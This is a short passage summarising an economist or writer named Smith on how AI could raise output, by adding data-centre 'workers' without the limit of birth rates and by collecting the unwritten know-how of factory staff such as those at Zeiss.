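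Smith still believes AI could bring very large gains, even if it never thinks much better than a clever person. This is because a company can build another data centre whenever it has the money, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. He compares this to finding a way to make more land in any city. With robots to do physical work, he thinks the result would be another industrial revolution. These gains would come from having more workers, so they don't depend on whether human limits have hidden any patterns.

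Smith's other two routes, collecting the unwritten knowledge of workers like those at Zeiss and using cloud laws, are closer to the original argument. Collecting that knowledge could let lagging companies catch up with the leaders. He expects many of the improvements an AI suggests to a factory to fail, so the factory would still have to test them one by one.
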